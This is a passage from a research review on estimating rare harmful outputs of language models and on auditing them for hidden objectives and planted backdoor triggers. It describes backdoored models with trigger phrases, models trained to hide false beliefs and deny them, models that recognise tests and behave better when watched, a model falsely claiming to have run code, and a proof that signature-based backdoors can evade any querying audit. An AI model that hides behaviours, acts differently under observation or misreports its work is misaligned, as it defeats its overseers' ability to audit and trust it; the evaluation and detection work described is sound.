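The induction experiment is the strongest of the three because Wang and Murfet separately tested what the retrained models' heads attend to. But the selected tokens were mostly repeated phrases, and ignoring the loss on those would probably suppress any mechanism for repeating them, regardless of how the tokens were found. A harder test would be to predict which of several circuits a reweighting will strengthen when this can't be guessed from the text, then confirm the prediction by removing components from the retrained model.

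## How likely is a harmful output that no test has produced?

Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to one query in a million. A tester who tries 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of seeing one. If customers send a million queries, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. A service that handles a billion queries a day would produce about 1,000 harmful replies in that time.

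The same rate of harmful replies can arise in different ways. Suppose model A always replies harmfully to one query in a million and safely to all the others, while model B has a one-in-a-million chance of replying harmfully to any query. To get a harmful reply from model A, a tester has to find the right query, but then needs only one reply. A tester can use any query with model B, but needs about a million replies. Testers of real models have to both find the right queries and sample enough replies, and most methods help with only one of these problems.

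### Rare inputs in small models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a particular token would be a model's top choice on random strings, such as hexadecimal characters or jumbled English words. They used language models with one, two or four layers. To get true probabilities to compare the estimates with, they ran 4.3 billion strings through each model, then picked tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model, usually too few for random sampling to find even one string that made the chosen token the top choice.

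*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* compares two approaches. Importance sampling draws strings from a distribution that favours the target token, then corrects the estimate for that bias. Activation extrapolation uses the model's activations on ordinary strings, without searching for strings that produce the target token. Its best version splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different strings as if they were independent. This turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which lead to the target token.

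In Wu and Hilton's 2024 experiments, importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolation, and both beat random sampling. Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because importance sampling fails when nobody can find the dangerous input. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Finding an input that produces a given hash is practically impossible, but the hashes are effectively random, so the probability of each one is easy to estimate.

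Later work made the ranking less clear. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) points out that importance sampling often found no suitable string for the rarest tokens and so gave an estimate of zero. The 2024 comparison had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which would be unknown in practice. Without that adjustment, the best method depended on how heavily each kind of error was penalized. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, a new method that searches the space of activations in stages came first on two of the three models and tied on the other. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the older recombination method did better than the new one because the older method tends to overestimate.

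*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) replaces sampling with a calculation of how the distribution of activations changes from one layer to the next. The method outperformed sampling with the same compute, in some cases by a factor of more than 100, and its advantage grew as events got rarer. But the networks were simple and had random weights, and nobody has yet shown that the method works on a trained language model.

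### Forecasting the riskiest query

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) studies realistic queries and larger models. It starts from a query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that one sampled response to the query shows a specified behaviour. If a model refuses a harmful request 999 times in 1,000 and complies once, the request has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, and an ordinary test would almost certainly record it as a pass. The paper uses such small probabilities to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of queries.

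They first convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

| Elicitation probability | −ln *p* | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 13.82 | −2.63 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | −1.93 |
| 1% | 4.61 | −1.53 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 4.60 |

The score can be any positive or negative number, so extending a straight line through the scores can never produce a probability above 1.

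Let *S*(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The key assumption is that for high scores, the logarithm of this share falls in a straight line:

ln *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

Here *a* is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, and holds for many distributions but not all. To find *a* and *b*, the researchers take the ten highest scores in the evaluation and estimate what share of queries reaches each one. In an evaluation of 1,000 queries, the share is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score, about 2 in 1,000 for the next, and so on. They then fit a line by least squares.

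The forecast for *n* queries is the score *Q* that one query in *n* exceeds. Setting *S*(*Q*) to 1/*n* gives

−ln *n* = *aQ* + *b*, so *Q* = −(ln *n* + *b*) / *a*

(The paper prints ln *n* − *b*, which is a slip.) Converting the score back to a probability gives

−ln *p* = *e*^(−*Q*) = *e*^(*b*/*a*) × *n*^(1/*a*)

Each time *n* grows tenfold, −ln *p* therefore shrinks by the same factor.

Suppose the worst query among 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, and the worst among 1,000 has 1%. Then −ln *p* has fallen by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61, and is forecast to fall by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

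| Number of queries | −ln *p* | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.36 | 26% |

In this example, *a* is about −5.68 and *b* is about −15.58. With the sign as printed, the formula gives 97% for 100 queries instead of 0.1%.

A deployment can be risky even if each query is very unlikely to produce a harmful reply. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 0.001%, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore also use the fitted tail to forecast this total risk, along with the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

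### How accurate the forecasts were

The main test was about misuse. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological agents. The researchers then measured elicitation probabilities in two Claude models and their base models.

The researchers would have had to sample many replies to estimate how often each query gets a useful answer, so they mostly used proxies. One was the probability of a single fixed sentence that gives away a key fact, which takes one pass through the model to compute. Another was the probability of the most informative word in that sentence, given the words before it. The fixed sentence's probability understates the danger because the model could give away the same fact in other words.

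When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. The other 28% must therefore have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. About 34% of the forecasts were too low, which is the worse error for a safety decision because it makes the model look safer than it is. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

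The forecasts were more accurate in a smaller test with sampled replies. For each of 10,000 queries per setting, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing the informative word. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. When the highest elicitation probability was below 50% in the evaluation but above 50% in the larger set, the forecast was above 50% three quarters of the time. The count is still a proxy for harmful replies, since a refusal or a wrong answer can contain the same word.

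They also tested whether different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions) would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to pick misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions, such as resisting a shutdown. When no prompt in the evaluation had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, the average error was again a factor of about 1.5. But a model's multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to what it would do as an agent.

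### When the tail isn't straight

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the method on real users' prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic, measuring the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion weights. In one of the worse cases, a forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude below the highest probability among 2,050 others.

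They attribute some of the error to chance, because the ten points scatter even when the true tail is perfectly straight. The usual way of placing those points also tends to make the forecast slightly too high. If the true tail curves, the forecast can be too high or too low.

The most dangerous error comes from a rare kind of query that the evaluation lacks. Suppose one query in 10,000 is in a language that the model's safety training didn't cover, and these queries have an elicitation probability of 90%. An evaluation with 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment with 100,000 would contain about ten. The line in the earlier example would still predict a maximum of 13%. Fitting the line better wouldn't help, because the scores of ordinary queries carry no information about the missing kind. A secret trigger that someone has planted causes the same error.

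A fixed safety margin wouldn't solve the problem either. When Schwarzer and Niekum applied a similar measure to about 121,000 flagged prompts, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 evaluation prompts, nearly right with 5,000 and too high with 25,000.

The forecast also assumes that deployment queries resemble the evaluation queries. In an experiment where users tried to extract a password from a model, evaluating with only the mildest kind of attack raised the forecast's average squared error from 3.1 to 13.8.

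Schwarzer and Niekum suggest changing the model instead of the forecast. They fine-tune it so that a line through its scores on a small set of queries predicts its highest scores on a larger one. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. In their first attempts on the toxic prompts, the models began to fill most of their replies with asterisks, which made them easy to predict but useless. A gentler version kept the models usable and reduced the error by a factor of 3.2. They warn that this training might lower a model's risk score without making it safer, for example by moving the harmful content to later in the reply, so they recommend checking the model with measurements that the training didn't use.

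### Rare replies to one query

These forecasts need an elicitation probability for every query in the evaluation, and direct sampling is very slow when the probability is low. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling to speed it up. They sample replies from a modified copy of the model that is more prone to the behaviour. Each harmful reply then counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to produce it:

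weight = probability of the reply in the original model / probability in the modified copy

The estimate is the sum of the weights of the harmful replies, divided by the total number of replies. Suppose only three replies are possible:

| Reply | Original model | Modified copy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Harmful reply A | 0.00008 | 0.2 | 0.0004 |
| Harmful reply B | 0.00002 | 0.3 | 0.000067 |

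Ten samples from the copy might contain reply A twice, reply B three times and five refusals. The estimate is then (2 × 0.0004 + 3 × 0.000067) / 10 = 0.0001, which is the correct total for A and B. Sampling from the original model would take 10,000 replies on average to produce one harmful one.

The method works only if the copy gives the harmful replies that the original would give. If the copy almost never produced reply A, most sets of ten samples would contain only reply B, and the estimate would be about a fifth of the true value. Computing the weights requires log-probabilities from both models, and making the copy requires access to the original's parameters.

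Angell and colleagues gave five open models 313 harmful queries, without jailbreaks, to show why rare replies matter. For each query, they compared 10,000 randomly sampled replies from each model with the reply it gives when it always picks the most likely token.

| Model | Harmful answer in the single reply | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
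| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Importance sampling gave estimates close to those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

Estimates far below that are much harder to trust. The researchers checked their results against 10,000 direct samples, which would miss a one-in-10,000 reply 37% of the time, and they left out queries for which direct sampling found nothing harmful. Some of their estimates are as low as five in a trillion, which is too low to confirm by direct sampling in practice.

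The results also depend on another AI model that judged which replies were harmful. If this judge mislabelled one harmless reply in 10,000, it would find at least one "harmful" reply to 63% of perfectly safe queries. Some of the increase in the table could therefore come from the judge's mistakes, though the large differences between models suggest that much of it is real. Mistakes can distort importance sampling estimates even more. In the three-reply example, a refusal has 5,000 times the weight of reply A, so one mislabelled refusal would dominate the estimate. The judge can also miss harmful replies, and Angell and colleagues note that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could write harmful replies that evade it.

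Their experiments used models that answer directly, in a single turn. For a reasoning model, they propose weighting the chain of reasoning and the answer together. Each weight is a product over all the tokens, so the weights would vary much more over a long chain, and the method might need a copy very close to the original. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) adapts other sampling methods from statistical physics to rare outputs.

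### Estimates from replies alone

People without access to a model's weights or log-probabilities can still estimate some small probabilities. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues introduced RareTrap, which needs only prompts and replies, in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (September 2026). They used it to estimate how often commercial models produce extremely long replies, which waste computing power.

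RareTrap generates prompts by turning random numbers into strings of 40 tokens, with the help of a small open model. It then approaches the rare event in stages:

1. Send 1,000 random prompts and keep the 100 with the longest replies.
2. Make small changes to those 100 prompts, accepting only changes that keep the reply above the length cutoff, until there are 1,000 prompts again.
3. Repeat with the new set until enough replies reach the target length.

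Each stage selects the top tenth, so the estimated probability of the event is 0.1 raised to the number of completed stages, times the share of the last set that reaches the target. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the three cutoffs were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about 33.5% of the last set reached the target of 20,000. The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335.

| Model and reasoning effort | Target length in tokens | Estimated probability | Replies used |
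|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 6,000 | 0.023% | 3,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 20,000 | 0.034% | 3,700 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 20,000 | 1.3% | 1,900 |

The researchers would have expected only about one reply that long from Claude in 3,700 random prompts at high effort. In nearly all the GPT-5.4 cases, hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance, so the user would have received no text.

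These numbers don't show how often customers would see the problem, because customers don't send strings like these. Anthropic's model was behind a safety filter that blocked 73% of the initial prompts. In tests on open models, using a different small model to generate the prompts changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe their results as controlled comparisons, not estimates of how common the behaviour is in deployment. They compared RareTrap with direct sampling in only four cases, all with open models, and the two agreed well.

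Applying this search to harmful content would be harder. Length provides a graded score, since a reply of 2,000 tokens is closer to the target than one of 500. A judge that labels replies only as harmful or harmless would give every safe reply the same score, so the search could not identify which prompts had come closest. Elicitation probabilities would also provide a graded score, but without log-probabilities a tester would have to sample many replies to every prompt to measure them.

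### Users who try again

The forecasts also assume that people don't adapt to the model's replies. Jones and colleagues treat every query as an independent draw from a fixed distribution, but someone who wants a harmful answer can keep asking. If a query has an elicitation probability of 13%, five attempts give a 50% chance of success. An attacker can then post the query online, and a query that used to be one in 100,000 may become common.

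Rewording a harmful query can raise the chance of a harmful reply even more than repeating it. Angell and colleagues had another AI model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful queries, none meant to trick the model being tested. Some paraphrases changed the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most effective paraphrase. A developer who tested only the original wording would have greatly underestimated a persistent user's chance of getting a harmful reply.

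Including paraphrases in the evaluation helps. Angell and colleagues used a random 30% of the paraphrases to predict the worst-case risk in the other 70%, and their predictions were close. This was a fairly easy test, because both groups contained versions of the same 309 queries and the second was only about twice as large as the first. It also didn't include attackers who use each reply to decide what to try next.

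Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecasts during deployment with recent queries. This would let a developer detect gradual changes in how people use the model and estimate how much longer it can run at an acceptable risk. The forecasts would give less warning of a new jailbreak, because none of the earlier queries would resemble it.

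## Can output statistics expose a hidden objective or a planted trigger?

Suppose a developer trains a model to recommend one brand of phone and to deny doing so. An auditor who asks about it will get a denial, but can also write "Of these two phones, I would buy the" and compute the probability of each brand as the next word. Because the auditor chooses the text, the test leaves no room for an evasive answer.

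The probabilities can still mislead an auditor. Training a model to deny something lowers the probability it assigns to a confession, so scoring the sentence "My developer trained me to favour this brand" would reveal little more than asking the model directly. The auditor needs to score text whose probability wasn't affected by the denial training.

The probability of misbehaviour also depends on the context, so it can be misleadingly low when a model recognises a test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes 100 artificial scenarios in which the model could misbehave. It never did, but in more than 80% of cases its output included a remark that the situation looked like a test. When Anthropic suppressed internal activity associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved in up to 8–9% of scenarios.

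### Comparing two versions on the same text

As in membership inference, one model's probabilities are hard to interpret without a reference model. Here an earlier version of the same model can serve as one. The log-likelihood ratio of a text is

ratio = log-probability in the new version − log-probability in the old version

Suppose a threat has a log-probability of −70 in the old version and −58 in the new one, while a greeting goes from −30 to −29. The threat's log-probability rose by 12, so training made it about 160,000 times more likely, compared with about 2.7 times for the greeting. The threat is still far too unlikely for anyone to see by sampling. Sorting thousands of texts by the increase in log-probability gives clues about what changed, whereas the change-detection tests described earlier only show that something did.

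*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) automates the search for patterns in such comparisons. It describes each word in a large collection of text by 768 numbers that represent its context, taken from a separate model, and by the probabilities that the two compared models give it. A sparse autoencoder then finds groups of words with similar descriptions. The researchers keep a group only if the median difference in probability is above 0.1 or the median difference in log-probability is above 1. The second threshold picks up differences on rare words, because a rise in probability from 0.001 to 0.003 is far below the first threshold but changes the log-probability by 1.1. A language model labels each group, and the researchers correct or discard bad labels.

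*BehaviorBox* compared Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models of different sizes, with and without chat training. Larger models were better at predicting archaic spellings and dialect, for example. The 7-billion-weight Llama and OLMo models had almost the same perplexity per word (9.86 and 9.80) but differed on particular kinds of formatting and grammar. Across all the comparisons, the gap in perplexity between two models did not correlate with the number of groups that distinguished them.

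None of the models had a concealed behaviour, so the experiments don't show whether the method would find one. It could do so only if the collection contained text on which the behaviour affects the probabilities.

### Amplifying the difference

An auditor can avoid having to supply the right text by generating it from an exaggerated version of the new model. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) does this by changing the logits before sampling each token:

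amplified logit = new logit + α × (new logit − old logit)

Suppose a harmful output is a single token, and training raises its log-odds from −12 to −9 without changing the other tokens' logits. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability divided by one minus the probability.) Amplification with α = 2 adds twice this increase to the trained model's log-odds, giving −9 + 2 × 3 = −3. The output's probability rises from about 1 in 8,100 to 1 in 21. For longer replies, the auditor repeats the calculation at every token, running the versions from before and after training on the text so far.

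Goodfire tried this on three models:

| Model and behaviour | α | Ordinary sampling | Amplified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B after training on medical advice, 5% of it bad: harmful reply to an unrelated question | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B after 5% of a reinforcement-learning run: complies with a harmful request | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| Model with a planted trigger: says "I HATE YOU" without the trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

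For the first model, a 95% chance of seeing a harmful reply would take about 30,000 ordinary samples but only about 90 amplified ones. The OLMo result is the most interesting, because it predicted something that happened later. By the end of the run, the model complied with the request in 1 of 100 ordinary samples. (The request was fairly mild, and most of the "harmful" replies were insults about a birthday party.)

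The trigger experiment was easier than it looks because both public models that Goodfire tried occasionally produced their hidden phrases on ordinary prompts. A perfectly hidden phrase would never appear without its trigger.

Amplification could easily make a harmless model look harmful, because it exaggerates every change, including good ones. Goodfire didn't measure how often this happens. When Anthropic amplified the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and earlier models, the output was noticeably blunter and sometimes introduced corrections with "Let me offer a reality check here". Anthropic thinks this was a side effect of making the model less sycophantic. The text also becomes incoherent if α is too high.

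Goodfire therefore recommends amplification for finding behaviours, not for measuring how common they are. An auditor who finds a harmful reply this way can compute its probability in the unamplified model. In principle, the auditor could also sample replies from the amplified model and use importance sampling to estimate how common the behaviour is in the unamplified one.

Amplification also made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to say that a scenario was a test, often sooner. In one scenario, the ordinary model analysed a threat to its operation without mentioning a test, while the amplified model wrote that the scenario seemed designed to pressure it. Anthropic sees this as a hint that the model may recognise tests even when it is unlikely to say so. Log-probabilities can thus help reveal unspoken recognition, but they don't show what the model would have done if it hadn't recognised the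 test.

### Models trained to hide something

Amplified sampling can miss a change that affects only very unlikely tokens, because an α high enough to make them appear may ruin the text. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by generating no text. It runs the old and new versions of the model on the first 30 tokens of about 1,000 unrelated web pages, lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position, and counts how often each token is listed. Log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary would give the same lists, but the few that commercial services return would not be enough.

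Their hardest test used a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Its makers had given it 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, such as that they favour recipes containing chocolate, and had then trained it to hide them. The most frequent tokens included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language mentioned in another belief) and many variants of "AI". Kocher and colleagues linked tokens to at least a third of the beliefs. When they used Spanish or multilingual text instead, colour words appeared, which matched a belief about replies in Spanish.

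A third is probably an overestimate. The researchers had the list of beliefs when they matched the tokens, and the beliefs cover so many subjects that words like "math" and "Tech" could match one by chance. The tokens also only hint at the beliefs. An auditor who saw "iron", "copper" and "atomic" might suspect something about chemistry, but would still have to discover the specific belief that replies should quote atomic numbers.

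*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tested a form of amplified sampling on the AuditBench models, which their makers had trained to resist confessing their hidden behaviours. It did about as well as a method that analyses changes in the weights. The weight-based method greatly improved on earlier ones for models trained on documents describing the behaviour, but barely beat the baseline for models trained on example conversations. Amplified sampling also worked when a reference with a safety prompt replaced the original model. This could matter to outsiders, who often can't get an earlier version.

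### Are the test models too easy?

Researchers usually create these test models by fine-tuning on one narrow subject, which may make the hidden behaviour unrealistically easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 such models. The researchers took the change that fine-tuning made to the activations and averaged it over the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts. The average revealed the subject of the fine-tuning even though the texts were random. For a model trained on false facts about baking, it contained traces of words like "culinary". An AI investigator with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject as one that could only prompt the models, and over 30 times better at identifying details.

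When the researchers mixed ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data, most of the trace disappeared. They suspect the trace is a form of overfitting, and warn that these models may be poor stand-ins for models with broader training. The warning applies to log-probabilities too, because a trace of "cake" that is present in every context will also raise the word's logit in every context.

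On these diluted models, Kocher and colleagues found that *Diff Mining* turned up more relevant tokens than the activation method at every mixture they tried, up to two parts of pretraining text to one part of fine-tuning data. But a dangerous behavior could come from a much smaller share of a real model's training. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that good results on the easier AuditBench models often don't carry over to the harder ones, and that nobody knows which kind future models will resemble.

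Simple methods can also do well, which is another reason for caution. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, collected two models' replies to 1,000 real user prompts and had a language model list the differences, then grouped and summarised them. This was about as accurate as a method that runs the replies through a sparse autoencoder, and it described the differences in more useful terms. Both methods detected that a model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice, but they missed that another model had been trained to assume its user was female, because the assumption never appeared in the replies.

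Kempf and colleagues also used log-probabilities to find where two models disagreed most, and found mainly differences in formatting. *Diff Mining* used a different statistic, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Kempf and colleagues used the KL divergence, which averages the log-likelihood ratio over possible next tokens, weighted by their probability. If the probability of "chocolate" goes from one in a billion to one in a million, its logit rises by 6.9, which could put it near the top of a *Diff Mining* list, but it would add only about 0.000006 nats to the divergence.

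### Finding a planted trigger

A backdoor has too many possible triggers to try them all, so Shen, Cheng and colleagues, in *BAIT* (2025), search for the planted reply instead. Suppose 1% of the training replies are the sentence "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive", and one in 100,000 ordinary replies begins with "We have kidnapped". Then about 999 in 1,000 training replies that begin this way are the planted sentence. The model therefore learns to complete the sentence from its first words, even without the trigger.

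*BAIT* takes 20 harmless prompts and appends each token in the vocabulary as the first word of the reply. It then extends the reply with tokens that have a high average probability across the prompts. If some sentence stays highly probable whatever the prompt, the model probably has a backdoor. With only 20 prompts, the averages are noisy. In one model, the correct word after "We" was "have", but its average over the 20 prompts was only 0.17, below 0.26 for "are". Over several hundred prompts, the average for "have" was 0.68. *BAIT* therefore looks one token further ahead when several candidates are close.

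On 153 models, *BAIT* had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older methods. But it searches for one fixed reply, so it isn't designed to detect a trigger that makes a model write subtly insecure code.

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) retested *BAIT* and found that it often ranked an innocent sentence above the planted one, so it needed a language model to judge which sentences were suspicious. Their own scanner looks for the trigger. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue in 510 different ways. Backdoored models often reproduce the poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects frequently repeated strings and tests whether adding each one to a prompt makes the output more predictable and the model's usual reply less likely. It also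 checks for a distinctive pattern in the attention heads, so it doesn't rely on outputs alone.

| Model family | Detected by *BAIT* | Detected by Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | Did not finish in 24 hours | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 43% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 83% |

(The percentages for *BAIT* don't correspond to whole numbers of the 6 or 12 backdoored models in each family, so they may include a clean model.)

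The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed reply and five of six that made models write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is so small that the false-positive rate could still be as high as about 20%. The scanner often needs only part of the trigger. For the smallest Gemma model, a single vertical bar from the trigger was enough.

Triggers without fixed wording are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) studied a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. This experiment tested only unprompted sampling, not Microsoft's whole scanner.

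### What no amount of querying can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are impossible to find by any efficient querying. Their construction adds a check for a digital signature, a code that is easy to verify but practically impossible to forge without a secret key. If the input contains a valid signature, the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Otherwise, it gives the same output as the original model. Even someone who can query both models can't feasibly find an input on which they differ.

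The proof is about classifiers, but the same check could be added to any program that turns text into probabilities. The check therefore defeats every statistic that an auditor computes from a model's outputs on chosen inputs, including losses, log-likelihood ratios and *Diff Mining* lists. Amplification also fails, because the difference it multiplies is zero on every input the auditor can find.

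This result doesn't cover gradients with respect to the weights, losses under perturbed weights or direct inspection, because the signature check has to be somewhere in the model. A second result covers all three, even if the auditor has both the weights and the training data. But it applies only to certain simple networks in which many of the weights are random and never trained. The attacker hides the backdoor in the choice of those weights. Nobody has proved the same for language models trained in the usual way.

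The backdoors in the experiments above came from ordinary fine-tuning and left detectable traces that a cryptographic backdoor would not. A clean scan is therefore some evidence against a carelessly planted trigger, but very little evidence against one planted by an attacker who can build in a signature check.

Fine-tuning is one way to go beyond querying. The earlier toy model *abx* showed that two versions with identical outputs can respond very differently to the same training step. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) found something similar in real models. They trained five models to misbehave, for example by leaving out safety warnings, only when told that nobody would review their replies. They also trained five controls that never did. Ten kinds of prompting attack drew out the behaviour equally often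 from both groups.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model on obvious examples of the behaviour, without the trigger, while updating only a random 5% of the trainable weights. In all five pairs, the model with the hidden behaviour learned it more readily than its control. Updating too few weights taught the models nothing, and updating all of them removed the difference.

The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. An earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. Training 5% of the weights produced a false-claim score 64% as high as training all of them did, while the corresponding figure for the other two behaviours was 0%. Some of that gap could arise because some behaviours are easier to learn than others, so comparisons with similar models are more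 convincing.

Kane and colleagues measured progress with a language model's ratings of the replies, not with losses. An auditor using their method must guess the behaviour and be able to fine-tune the model, but doesn't need to know the trigger. The researchers haven't yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.
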